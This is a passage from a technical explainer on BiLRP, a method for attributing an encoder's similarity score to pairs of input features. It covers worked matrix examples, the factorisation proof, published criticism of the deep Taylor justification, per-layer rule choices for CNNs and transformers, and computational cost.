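| 1 | x' = (3, 2) | 2/5 | (0.6, 1.2) | 4.8, −0.8 |
| 2 | x = (1, 1) | 1/3 | (2/3, 1/3) | −1/3, 4/3 |
| 2 | x' = (3, 2) | 1/5 | (2.4, 1.2) | −0.6, 1.6 |

The factors in each row add up to the corresponding embedding number. For the pair x_1 and x'_1, the first output contributes 4/3 · 4.8 = 6.4 and the second contributes (−1/3) · (−0.6) = 0.2. The full matrix is

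R = [6.6, −1.6; −2.4, 2.4]

which adds up to 5, like the LRP-0 matrix, but with much less cancellation between positive and negative entries.

Pooling layers have no weights of the usual kind, but max-pooling, min-pooling and average pooling are all positively homogeneous. For these layers BiLRP uses the near-origin expansion from the start of this section, applied to one layer:

R_jj' = Σ_kk' [ a_j a_j' g_jk g_j'k' / Σ_jj' a_j a_j' g_jk g_j'k' ] R_kk'

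Here g_jk is the slope of a_k with respect to a_j. In max-pooling, the slope is 1 for the largest activation in the pool and 0 for the others, so all the relevance of a pair of pools goes to the pair of largest activations. For example, if one pool holds 3 and 5 and the other holds 2 and 1, the pair (5, 2) receives all the relevance.

### From the pair rule to separate LRP passes

Applying the pair rule directly would require storing a score for every pair of neurons at every layer, which is 10 billion scores for a layer with 100,000 neurons. BiLRP avoids this because the matrix of pair scores factorises at every layer into R_jj' = Σ_m R_jm R_j'm, where R_jm is an ordinary LRP score for embedding dimension m. The preprint proves this by induction, starting from the embedding.

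The dot product at the embedding layer multiplies only matching dimensions, so the relevance of a pair is a_k a_k' if k = k' and 0 otherwise. This equals Σ_m R_km R_k'm if R_km is a_k when k = m and 0 otherwise. These R_km values form the starting vectors in step 2 of the recipe.

Now suppose that R_kk' = Σ_m R_km R_k'm holds at some layer. In the pair rule, each term of the denominator is a number from the x branch times a number from the x' branch, so the double sum splits:

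Σ_jj' a_j a_j' ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j'k') = (Σ_j a_j ρ(w_jk)) · (Σ_j' a_j' ρ(w_j'k'))

The numerator splits in the same way, and so does each product R_km R_k'm. The sum over pairs kk' then becomes a product of a sum over k and a sum over k':

R_jj' = Σ_m [ Σ_k (a_j ρ(w_jk) / Σ_j a_j ρ(w_jk)) R_km ] · [ Σ_k' (a_j' ρ(w_j'k') / Σ_j' a_j' ρ(w_j'k')) R_k'm ]

Each bracket is the standard LRP-gamma rule for one input and one embedding dimension. The layer below therefore has the same factorised form, and the same argument applies at each layer down to the input. The proof for pooling layers is the same, except that the slopes g replace ρ(w).

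The proof requires only that the numerator and denominator each factor into one term per branch, so it covers many rules besides LRP-gamma. The small constant that prevents division by zero has to be added to each branch's sum, because adding a single constant to the denominator of the pair rule breaks this factorisation. The factorisation is also why BiLRP, a second-order method, needs only first-order propagation rules.

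### The three propositions

Both versions of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* state three results about BiLRP.

**Proposition 1.** For deep ReLU networks with zero biases, the entries of the pairwise relevance matrix add up to y(x, x'). Summing the pair rule over j and j' makes the numerator equal to the denominator, so Σ_jj' R_jj' = Σ_kk' R_kk'. Repeating this at every layer shows that the total stays the same from the embedding to the input. This requires a nonzero denominator wherever there is relevance to pass on. Hidden layers meet this condition because ReLU activations are never negative, so if a neuron has a positive weighted sum, the sum with ρ applied to the weights is at least as large. Input values can be negative, in which case the denominator can be zero. For example, with inputs (−1, −1), weights (1, −2) and gamma = 1, the neuron outputs 1 but the denominator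 is −2 + 2 = 0.

**Proposition 2: with gamma = 0, BiLRP gives the same result as Hessian × Product.** Write each relevance score as R_jj' = a_j a_j' c_jj'. The journal version shows that the pair rule then becomes

c_jj' = Σ_kk' ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j'k') · (a_k/z_k) · (a_k'/z_k') · c_kk', with z_k = Σ_j a_j ρ(w_jk)

With gamma = 0, z_k is the neuron's weighted sum, so the ratio a_k/z_k is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, which is the slope of the ReLU. The formula is then the chain rule for the mixed second derivatives, so c at the input is the Hessian entry and R is Hessian × Product.

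The same formula shows what changes when gamma is above 0. At x = (1, 1.9) in the example network, the first neuron computes 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and its ReLU slope is 1, so Gradient × Input assigns 2 to x_1 and −1.9 to x_2. If x_2 rises to 2.1, the neuron switches off and both scores jump to 0. With gamma = 1, the ratio at x_2 = 1.9 is 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and the scores are about 0.19 and −0.09. They shrink smoothly to 0 as x_2 approaches 2. The journal version therefore describes BiLRP as building a "robustified Hessian", in which a continuous ratio replaces the abrupt ReLU slope.

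Proposition 2 also helps interpret the results on transformers. Vasileiou and Eberle use LRP-0 for every layer except attention, normalisation and activation, so their BiLRP is close to Hessian × Product on a modified encoder with certain factors held constant. Its advantage over plain Hessian × Product comes from holding those factors constant rather than from gamma.

Proposition 3 is meant to justify the relevance model by showing that at each layer R_jj' = a_j a_j' c_jj', where c_jj' is locally approximately constant. The proof is again by induction from the embedding, where c is exactly 0 or 1. In lower layers, c_jj' depends on a_j and a_j' only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect of any one, and through c_kk', which is nearly constant by assumption. The proof gives no bound on the error, so the claim is closer to a plausibility argument than a theorem.

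In the example network with gamma = 1, the value of c for x_1 and x'_1 is 2.2, since 1 · 3 · 2.2 = 6.6. Raising x_1 by 10% changes c only to about 2.32, so c is nearly constant close to the input. But if this layer sat on top of another one, x_1 would itself be the activation of a ReLU neuron, and the next expansion would use a reference point where that neuron reaches zero. With x_1 = 0 and x_2 still at 1, the first output becomes zero and c falls to 0.1. The expansion also relies on c being nearly constant at this reference point, where the approximation is poor.

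### Criticism of the Taylor argument

Sixt and Landgraf list BiLRP among the methods based on deep Taylor decomposition, and they conclude that the framework can't justify these methods. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer, which was meant to make good reference points easier to find, doesn't enlarge the region where valid reference points can lie, because the layers above still restrict it.

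Sixt and Landgraf then consider two ways of choosing reference points within that region. If the points don't move when the input changes slightly, the result is Gradient × Input, with the input measured from the reference point instead of from zero. BiLRP with gamma = 0 fits this case, since its step length is 1 and every reference point is the origin, and Proposition 2 gives the matching result for pairs. If the reference points move with the input, as they do for gamma above 0, the formula gains a term containing the derivative of the reference point. Deep Taylor decomposition puts almost no limit on that derivative, so a suitable choice of reference points could justify any explanation. The usual rules drop the extra term by treating c as a constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that no single constant can hold for all inputs, and that a local one is valid only while the reference point stays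 in the input's linear region.

Deng and colleagues note that Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks and suggest using softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to reason about them. But the expansion is still difficult with smooth activations. Sixt and Landgraf show that each further layer then adds a higher derivative, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n.

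They also checked reference points numerically, using 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases. With gamma = 1, only 38.70% of the reference points had the same gradient as the input, whereas the theory requires all of them to. The network output was exactly the same as at the input for 13.85% of the points, although a reference point should remove the output being explained.

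These percentages are weaker evidence against BiLRP than the proofs. The published pseudocode sets the distance to the reference point from the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation in the same paper uses the neuron's activation. The pseudocode produces the right relevance scores, but its reference points match the derived ones only where relevance and activation are equal. When the distance is set from the activation, BiLRP's search line ends where the neuron reaches zero and never makes a hidden activation negative. The falling value of c in the example network shows that the underlying objection still applies, because the reference point there is correct and the neuron above it still switches off.

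Sixt, Granz and Landgraf raised a more practical concern earlier, in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that the explanations of several backward methods, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, didn't depend on the parameters of the later layers. The cause is the z⁺ rule, which LRP-gamma approaches as gamma grows. This rule uses only positive weights, so the backward pass multiplies many matrices without negative entries. Their product quickly approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector.

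For BiLRP this would remove the information about pairs. Suppose every column of F were a multiple of one list r whose entries add up to 1. Conservation would then force F_im = r_i φ_m(x), and likewise for x', so that

R_ii' = Σ_m r_i φ_m(x) · r'_i' φ_m(x') = r_i r'_i' y(x, x')

The pairwise matrix would be the product of two one-sided heatmaps and would not show which features match. Its entries would still add up to y, and it would pass the symmetry checks.

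Sixt and Landgraf confirmed the problem on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Across 1,000 z⁺ heatmaps, explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one hardly changed the heatmap. The heatmaps did highlight the correct objects, so checking only where the relevance falls would not have revealed the failure.

In the same year, several developers of LRP defended it against a related criticism. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examine tests that replace a network's later weights with random ones, on the assumption that the heatmap should change. They show that a heatmap of pure noise does very well on these tests. They also argue that if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can make it relevant, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure after the weights are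 randomized. In tests that blur parts of the image, several LRP variants tracked the network's output much better than gradient methods did. These findings weaken one kind of evidence against LRP but don't answer the objection about reference points.

BiLRP's main algebraic results don't depend on answering Sixt and Landgraf's objection. The fractions in the pair rule add up to 1 however they are derived, so conservation holds for any such rule on an encoder without biases. The factorisation follows from splitting a double sum. Hessian × Product uses a single expansion of the whole score, and its reference pair lies in the same linear region as the inputs, as Sixt and Landgraf require.

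The case for gamma above 0 depends on the layer-by-layer reading. The Taylor argument shows that LRP-gamma corresponds to one possible choice of reference points, but it gives no reason to prefer that choice or any particular gamma, and c is nearly constant only close to the actual activations. The journal version's account of a Hessian with smoother slopes still holds because it follows from the formula for c, but experiments would have to show whether smoother slopes give better explanations. The developers' warning that replacing LRP with another method in step 2 would lose the deep Taylor interpretation is also weaker than it seems.

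Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind and that studies should report them alongside the heatmap. For BiLRP, this means stating the rule and the value of gamma for each layer, how biases are treated, and any factors the backward pass holds constant. Two matrices for the same pair of inputs can both sum to the score and still differ as much as [15, −8; −12, 10] and [6.6, −1.6; −2.4, 2.4].

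## Preparing the encoder and choosing a rule for each layer

Those two matrices differ only because of gamma. On a real encoder, a user makes several other choices before setting gamma, and each changes what the matrix explains or whether its entries sum to the similarity score.

### Which layer and which score

BiLRP explains a dot product at one layer, so the first step is to choose the layer where the encoder ends. For a working search engine, this is the layer whose output the engine stores, because a matrix for any other layer explains a score that the engine doesn't use.

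Comparing explanations from different layers can help in choosing one. The journal version of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* does this for VGG-16. It counts every convolution, ReLU and pooling step as a separate layer, which gives 31 layers before the classifier. For pairs of face photographs, the similarity at layer 31 came from a few features such as the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it came from a broader set. The researchers suspected that the top layer had discarded too much, so they trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer. On a dataset with 605 people, accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31. On illustrations from early modern astronomy books, BiLRP found the same narrowing at layer 31, but the accuracies were close, at 98% and 96%. A narrow explanation is therefore a reason to test a layer, but not enough to rule it out.

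The score also depends on how the encoder summarises positions. At layer 31, VGG-16 keeps 512 numbers for each cell of a coarse grid, which is 4 × 4 for a picture 128 pixels wide. The dot product multiplies only matching cells, so it mostly compares things in similar places. The network that BiLRP's developers built for astronomical tables instead sums each of its 100 features over the whole page, and BiLRP then connects equal digits wherever they appear.

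Text encoders show the same effect. Vasileiou and Eberle computed two similarity scores with one BERT model, one from the embedding of the marker at the start of each text and the other from the average embedding of all tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads). On their main benchmark, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.20 for the first score and 0.47 for the second. In the explanations, pairs of nouns contributed most to the first score, while the largest positive contribution to the second came from pairing the separator markers of the two texts.

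The next choice is between a dot product and a cosine. If the lengths n and n' of the two embeddings are held constant, the cosine divides every column of F by n and every column of F' by n', and so divides every entry of the matrix by n n'. In the example network the embeddings are (1, 1) and (4, 1), so n n' = √2 · √17 ≈ 5.83. The LRP-0 matrix [15, −8; −12, 10] becomes [2.57, −1.37; −2.06, 1.71], which adds up to the cosine of 0.86. All signs and proportions stay the same, so a picture scaled to its largest entry looks identical. The choice matters when a user compares matrices for different pairs, because doubling x' doubles every entry for the dot product but does not change the entries for the cosine.

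Many encoders end with a step that scales the embedding to length one, and ordinary automatic differentiation passes through that step. Every column of the relevance factor then adds up to zero, because rescaling the input leaves the embedding unchanged. For the same pair of inputs the result is

[1.36, −1.36; −1.36, 1.36]

These entries add up to 0, although the cosine is 0.86. Removing the last step, explaining the dot product and then dividing by n n' fixes this. The same matrix also works for a system that ranks by distance, because the squared distance between two embeddings of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine.

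BiLRP can also explain some scores that involve an extra step after the dot product. To make VGG-16 recognise rotated illustrations, the developers computed the score for every combination of flips and rotations of the two pictures, kept the highest, and applied BiLRP to that combination. Rotating a picture only moves its pixels, so each pixel's relevance can be moved back to its original position.

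### Batch normalization, biases and residual connections

Most image encoders contain layers for which none of the rules so far is meant. Batch normalization is the commonest. After training, it applies a fixed formula to the weighted sum z of each neuron, using a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ together with a learned scale s and shift b:

z → s (z − μ)/σ + b

At test time, batch normalization is a linear step with a bias, so the user can fold it into the layer before it without changing the encoder's output. The merged weights are the old ones multiplied by s/σ, and the merged bias is s (b_0 − μ)/σ + b, where b_0 is the old bias. For example, suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1) and no bias, and is followed by batch normalization with μ = −1, σ = 2, s = 4 and b = 0. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 1 and the output is 4 · 2/2 = 4. The merged neuron has weights (4, −2) and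 a bias of 2, so it also outputs 4 − 2 + 2 = 4.

Merging matters most for gamma above 0. If s is negative, a positive weight in the convolution lowers the neuron's final output, so a rule applied to the convolution alone would favour the wrong inputs. The merged weights have the correct signs. The network must also be in evaluation mode, because during training batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch.

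The rule can either include the merged bias of 2 in the denominator or leave it out. The neuron has relevance 4 to pass on, and its contributions are 4 and −2 from the features and 2 from the bias. With the bias in the denominator, the features receive 4 and −2, and the bias's share of 2 is not passed on. Without it, the denominator is 2 and the features receive 8 and −4. This restores conservation by doubling both shares, but the shares can become very large when the weighted sum without the bias is close to zero. Keeping the bias in the denominator is safer, provided that the user reports how much of the score is missing.

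The gap is larger for pairs than for a single input because the losses multiply. If the columns of both relevance factors sum to 90% of their embedding numbers, the matrix sums to 0.9 · 0.9 = 81% of the score. If both inputs lose half their relevance, as in the example above, the matrix sums to a quarter of the score.

Residual connections need a different preparation. A residual block outputs a + g(a), where a is its input and g(a) is the result of passing a through a few layers. The addition is a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1, so LRP-0 divides the output relevance in proportion to a and g(a). If a is 3 and g(a) is −1, an output relevance of 2 splits into 3 for a and −1 for g(a).

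Zennit passes relevance itself backward, and PyTorch's ordinary addition would pass the full amount to both paths. The total would double at every block, so the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 would multiply it by 65,536. Zennit's built-in support for ResNets therefore replaces each addition with a separate module that applies a proportional rule, and it also merges the batch normalization. This support covers the ResNet blocks of the standard torchvision library. A ResNet from elsewhere may need its own adaptation, which can be checked using the column sums of F. Code that passes slopes backward and multiplies by the input at the end can leave the addition as it is, because the slope of a sum with respect to each part is 1.

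### Gamma in a single layer

The example network shows what gamma does when everything else is fixed:

| Gamma | Matrix | Sum of negative entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [15, −8; −12, 10] | −20 | 5 |
| 0.25 | [10.1, −4.1; −6.1, 5.1] | −10.2 | 5 |
| 1 | [6.6, −1.6; −2.4, 2.4] | −4 | 5 |
| ∞ | [4, 0; 0, 1] | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, each neuron passes relevance only to inputs with positive weights. The first neuron passes its relevance to x_1 and x'_1, which gives 1 · 4 = 4, and the second passes its relevance to x_2 and x'_2, which gives 1 · 1 = 1.

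The last matrix is the easiest to read, but it leaves out some of the encoder's behavior. With LRP-0, the entry for x_2 and x'_1 is −12 because these features push each of the two neurons in opposite directions. As gamma grows, the entry shrinks to 0, which is also the value for two features with no neuron in common. The 3 points that x_1 and x'_1 received because both suppress the second neuron also disappear.

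When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, even a small gamma substantially reduces the amounts of relevance passed back. Suppose a neuron's positive contributions add up to 10 and its negative ones to −9, giving an output of 1. LRP-0 passes back 10 and −9. With gamma = 0.1 the amounts are 5.5 and −4.5, and with gamma = 0.5 they are 2.5 and −1.5. If all of a neuron's contributions have positive weights, gamma does not change how its relevance is shared.

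### Gamma across many layers

A deep encoder can have the opposite problem. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron below it and 25% to the other one. Contributions of 3 and 1 produce these shares, whatever the gamma. The sharing matrix is [0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75]. Two embedding dimensions start with relevance 1 on each branch, so the score is 2, and at the top only matching neurons have any joint relevance. Going down, the scores become:

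| Layers passed | Column of F, dimension 1 | Matching pair | Non-matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 3 | (0.563, 0.438) | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| 4 | (0.531, 0.469) | 0.502 | 0.498 |

The four entries always add up to 2, so conservation holds throughout. After four layers the matrix is nearly uniform and no longer shows which features match. This information is lost faster for pairs than for heatmaps because BiLRP multiplies two blurred columns. After n layers the two numbers in a column differ by 0.5ⁿ, while the matching and non-matching pairs differ by 0.25ⁿ. A single heatmap from this network would still give visibly more relevance to the right neuron after four layers.

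LRP-0 fails in the other direction. If a neuron's contributions are 3 and −1, its shares are 1.5 and −0.5. With a sharing matrix of [1.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.5], each matching pair scores 2.5 and each non-matching pair −1.5 after one layer. After four layers the scores are 128.5 and −127.5, although the similarity score is still 2. Any small error in the shares grows along with the scores.

The blurring in the first example is a small case of the collapse towards rank one (all columns multiples of a single vector) that Sixt and colleagues proved for products of non-negative matrices. The collapse happens because multiplying by a non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of them. These mixtures lie inside the cone that the old columns span, and the cone narrows at each step. The theorem excludes some special cases, such as columns that don't overlap at all.

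Sixt and colleagues measured this effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and computed the cosine between the two results at every layer. For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT (a related method that compares the input with a reference input), the cosine rose to at least 0.99, though one LRP variant with a heavy weight on negative contributions converged less strongly on VGG-16. The same test works for BiLRP without an extra backward pass, because BiLRP already computes the columns of F. In the four-layer example, the cosine between the two columns is 0.6 after one layer and 0.992 after four. If the cosines between all the columns are near 1, the matrix has lost its information about pairs.

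The theorem covers the limit of infinite gamma, and Sixt and colleagues' main experiments don't include LRP-gamma at the moderate values that BiLRP uses. With finite gamma the sharing matrices keep some negative entries, which slows the convergence but may not prevent it. Another LRP rule in their tests, which weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, also converged. They also tested a mixed scheme, with LRP-0 in the last dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutions. The convergence began where the second rule took over, so the later layers could still change how strongly a region was highlighted, but not the details within it.

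Convolutions delay the collapse because each neuron passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood, so the features at one location blend together before distant locations do. For a similarity score at VGG-16's layer 31, BiLRP would therefore first lose the difference between features in the same grid cell. It could still connect the upper left of one picture with the upper left of the other, but it would not show whether the match was an eye or an ear. In ResNet-50, the last group of convolutions works on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so a few convolutions can spread relevance across the whole grid, and Sixt and colleagues found considerable mixing across the whole picture.

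*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets maps that barely react to changes in the weights differently. It argues that they represent the input information the network used, not scores for the inputs. This would make the maps easier to defend as visualizations, but it doesn't help BiLRP, which multiplies the numbers in two maps and needs each number to be a contribution to one particular embedding dimension.

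The journal version of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* shows both failures on a pair of photographs, a comparison missing from the preprint. The explanation was noisy with many negative scores at low gamma, and mostly positive and "less selective for the exact patterns of similarity" at high gamma. The developers preferred intermediate values, and in their test with known answers the best gamma was small but above 0. The photo comparison is one example judged by eye, though the toy calculation gives a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

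### Settings in published work

Both versions of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* use the same schedule for VGG-16, in which gamma falls from the lower layers to the upper ones:

| Layers | Convolutions among them | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | special rule for pixels |
| 2–10 | 3 | gamma = 0.5 |
| 11–17 | 3 | gamma = 0.25 |
| 18–24 | 3 | gamma = 0.1 |
| 25–31 | 3 | gamma = 0 (LRP-0) |

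PyTorch's copy of VGG-16 numbers its layers from 0, so layer 25 in this table is number 24 in the code.

The article gives the values without deriving them, but they fit the argument about depth. LRP-0 at the top keeps the embedding dimensions separate while the relevance still describes large parts of objects, and the higher gamma lower down suppresses noise where mixing affects only neighbouring pixels. For a score at layer 17, however, the same schedule begins at gamma = 0.25 and never uses LRP-0. Explanations from layers 17 and 31 therefore differ in both the layer explained and the mixture of rules.

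The special rule in layer 1 exists because pixels differ from ReLU activations. Pixel values usually go through a shift and a rescaling before they enter the encoder, so they can be negative, and a value of zero often means a mid-grey or dark pixel that is just as informative as any other. The rule, which comes from deep Taylor decomposition, uses the lowest possible value l_i and the highest possible value u_i of each pixel. The contribution of pixel i to neuron k is

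q_ik = x_i w_ik − l_i w_ik⁺ − u_i w_ik⁻

where w⁺ is the positive part of the weight and w⁻ the negative part. For a positive weight this is the weight times the distance from the lowest value, and for a negative weight it is the weight times the (negative) distance from the highest value. Either way the contribution can't be negative. Take weights (2, −1), pixels (0.5, 0.5) and a range from −1 to 1. The neuron's output is 0.5, which LRP-0 splits into 1 and −0.5. The pixel rule finds contributions of 3 and 0.5 and splits the output into about 0.43 and 0.07. The rule adds one more non-negative matrix to the chain. In VGG-16 that matrix spreads relevance over a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, which is harmless because the developers add up the scores over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels anyway.

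The developers set gamma to 0.5 in every convolution of their table network. The layers above the convolutions need no gamma. One of them detects pairs of neighbouring digits by taking the smaller of two activations, so a "12" is detected only if both a 1 and a 2 are present. The rule for such layers gives all the relevance to the smaller activation. If the network detects the 1 with strength 0.9 and the 2 with strength 0.6, the 2 receives all the relevance at that step. An explanation that highlights only one digit of a matched pair may therefore be correct.

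In *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of this network to about 10,000 pages of tables. They describe gamma in the supplement as controlling the robustness of the explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues used Zennit's default settings for ResNet-50 and give no numbers in their methods section. Anyone repeating the work should record the library version, since defaults can change.

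Because there are so few precedents, a new encoder needs some trial and error. A sensible start is the VGG-16 pattern, with LRP-0 in the top quarter of the layers and gamma rising to 0.5 towards the input, followed by one run with lower gamma values and one with higher values. A pair whose score changes sign between the runs is a poor basis for claims about the encoder.

### Transformers

The rules for transformers hold an input-dependent factor constant in the backward pass. In attention the factor is the attention weight, in layer normalisation it is the denominator, and in GELU it is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the input. The forward pass doesn't change, so the similarity score stays the same.

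**Attention.** The output of a head at position j is Σ_i p_ij h_i, where h_i is the signal from token i and p_ij is the attention weight. The rule holds the weights fixed and assigns token i relevance in proportion to p_ij h_i. For example, if two tokens have signals 4 and 2 and weights 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 3.5, and a relevance of 3.5 splits into 3 and 0.5. In a pairwise matrix, the credit for directing attention to a word is assigned to that word.

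**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of the activations before dividing. The subtraction is linear, so the backward pass keeps it. For activations (5, 1), the mean is 3 and the denominator is about 2, so the outputs are 1 and −1. The first output is the sum of 1.25 from the first activation and −0.25 from the second, and its relevance splits in that proportion. RMSNorm, a variant in many newer language models, skips the subtraction, so each neuron's relevance passes unchanged to the same neuron.

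**GELU.** With the factor fixed, the neuron passes its relevance down unchanged. The true slope of GELU gives different numbers, because it includes the change in the factor:

| Input z | Output | Slope times input | Fixed factor times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| −1 | −0.16 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

For z = −1 the ordinary slope even gives the wrong sign.

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely agrees on the last two rules. *HiLRP* holds the denominator fixed in its normalization layers and passes relevance unchanged through GELU. It also stops with an error if any normalization layer that depends on the input is still running in its original form. This check is useful because an overlooked layer produces a plausible matrix with the wrong total. *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find the internal components behind a language model's behaviour, applies equivalent rules to four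 model families. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) goes a little further by treating the whole normalization layer as an identity.

Newer language models add gated layers, which multiply two signals that both depend on the input. If the signals are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each signal by its slope assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. *RelP* gives half the relevance to each signal in the gated layers of the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. Holding the gate fixed would also keep the total at 6, but it would assign all of it to the other signal.

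There is less agreement on the rule for linear layers. *RelP* uses LRP-0, as Vasileiou and Eberle do, while *HiLRP* uses LRP-gamma with separate values for linear layers and convolutions. The loss of selectivity with depth is a reason to be cautious about LRP-gamma in a deep transformer, particularly when explaining pairs of features. None of these newer papers explains the similarity of two inputs, so their choices apply to BiLRP only by analogy.

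The real disagreement concerns attention. *HiLRP* holds the weights fixed, and *Playing the network backward* lists another recent method, DAVE, that does the same. AttnLRP also gives some of the relevance to the attention weights and passes it on through the softmax. For scores z_i and weights s_i, the softmax rule, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives from Gradient × Input, is

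R(z_i) = z_i · (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j))

For example, scores of 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 1 · (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second receives 0. The other 0.73 goes to a constant term in the softmax's linear approximation, so no token receives it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, which is true only if the constant term counts as a recipient. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) call the same kind of approximation stable but non-conservative. Their method, which explains the predictions of language models, sends separate backward signals through the attention weights and the token signals, then combines them using adjustable weights that sum to 1. This makes the disputed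 choice explicit but adds settings to report.

Fixed attention weights are the better default for BiLRP. Vasileiou and Eberle tested them on pairs of texts, and fixing the weights loses relevance only through biases, whereas any loss in the softmax would enter the matrix twice, once from each input. AttnLRP is useful for explaining why the encoder attended to a word at all. BiLRP can use it without changing the final product, because the softmax rule works on one input at a time.

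### Rules by layer type

| Layer type | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution or linear layer in a ReLU encoder | LRP-gamma, falling to 0 in the top layers | Less cancellation below, separate embedding dimensions above |
| First layer on pixels | Pixel rule with lowest and highest values | Pixels can be zero or negative |
| Linear layer in a transformer | LRP-0 | Used in the tests on text pairs; gamma is an option for single inputs |
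| Max-pooling or min-pooling | All relevance to the selected activation | Only that activation affects the output |
| Average or sum pooling | In proportion to the activations | The layer is linear |
| Batch normalization | Merge into the layer before it | Correct signs for gamma, same output |
| Bias | Keep in the denominator and report the gap | Avoids inflated scores |
| Residual addition | In proportion to the two summands | Prevents doubling of relevance |
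| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed | Conserves relevance, but gives no credit for steering attention |
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | Hold the denominator fixed | The ordinary slope loses almost all relevance |
| GELU and similar activations | Pass relevance unchanged | The ordinary slope gives wrong amounts and signs |
| Gated layer | Half to each factor | The ordinary slope counts the output twice |
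| Scaling the embedding to length one | Remove, then divide the matrix by n n' | Otherwise the entries add up to zero |

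## Reducing the cost for large embeddings

Running time is the main obstacle once the rules are fixed, because BiLRP makes one backward pass per embedding dimension for each input, and some embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Several shortcuts reduce the number of passes. Some compute the pairwise relevance matrix exactly, and others estimate it.

### Counting the passes

BiLRP's factorised form stores h scores per neuron for each input, instead of one score for every pair of neurons. According to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, this reduces the computation in each layer from the square of the number of neurons to the number of neurons times 2h.

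That is still a lot of work when h is large. For 128 × 128-pixel images, the embedding at VGG-16's last feature layer (layer 31) has 512 · 4 · 4 = 8,192 numbers, so one pair needs 16,384 passes. Lower layers need even more passes because the network has shrunk the grid fewer times by then. The embedding at layer 17, for example, has 256 · 16 · 16 = 65,536 numbers.

| Embedding | Dimensions h | Passes per pair |
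|---|---|---|
| Network for astronomical tables | 100 | 200 |
| BERT | 768 | 1,536 |
| Perception Encoder | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| SigLIP2 | 1,152 | 2,304 |
| VGG-16, layer 31 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| VGG-16, layer 17 | 65,536 | 131,072 |

The two VGG-16 rows assume 128 × 128 pixel images. *OPORP* (2023), a paper on compressing embeddings, gives a similar range. It lists 768 or 1,024 dimensions as typical for BERT-type encoders, 256 or 512 as common in retrieval systems, and 4,096, 8,192 or more for many computer vision applications.

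A single relevance pass takes roughly as much computation as running the encoder once. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) counts the operations in a linear layer and finds that training has three steps of equal size: the forward computation, the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the inputs. A relevance pass needs only the last of these. Attention takes even less computation if the attention weights stay fixed. *JAGG* (2026) counts two large matrix products in the forward pass of an attention layer and four in its ordinary backward pass, and with fixed weights only one of those four remains. LRP-gamma adds a second weighted sum per layer for its denominators. These sums are the same for every embedding dimension, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Recomputing them in every pass roughly doubles the running time.

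Vasileiou and Eberle report that explaining one pair of sentences with 768-dimensional embeddings takes around two minutes on a P100 graphics card with 12 GB of memory, or about 13 passes per second. The 1,379 sentence pairs in their benchmark would therefore take about 46 hours. The P100 dates from 2016, so newer hardware should be much faster. Processing several dimensions in one batch also saves time, as long as the copies of the input fit into memory.

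Methods that average gradients along a path need far more passes than BiLRP. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, compute the gradients at N points on the path, which takes N × h passes per text. For one sentence encoder, 50 points were enough to explain the score in terms of its ninth layer, close to the output. For the layers nearest the input, the error had not begun to converge even at 2,500 points. When h is 768, using 2,500 points takes 1.92 million passes per text, compared with 768 for BiLRP.

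### Random projection

BiLRP's developers shortened the embedding by adding a random projection, a linear layer with fixed random weights, after the last feature layer of VGG-16. They then explained the similarity of the shortened embeddings. Projecting to 100 dimensions reduces the passes for a pair from 16,384 to 200. They found the resulting explanations detailed enough and used the same projection for all the VGG-16 layers they compared.

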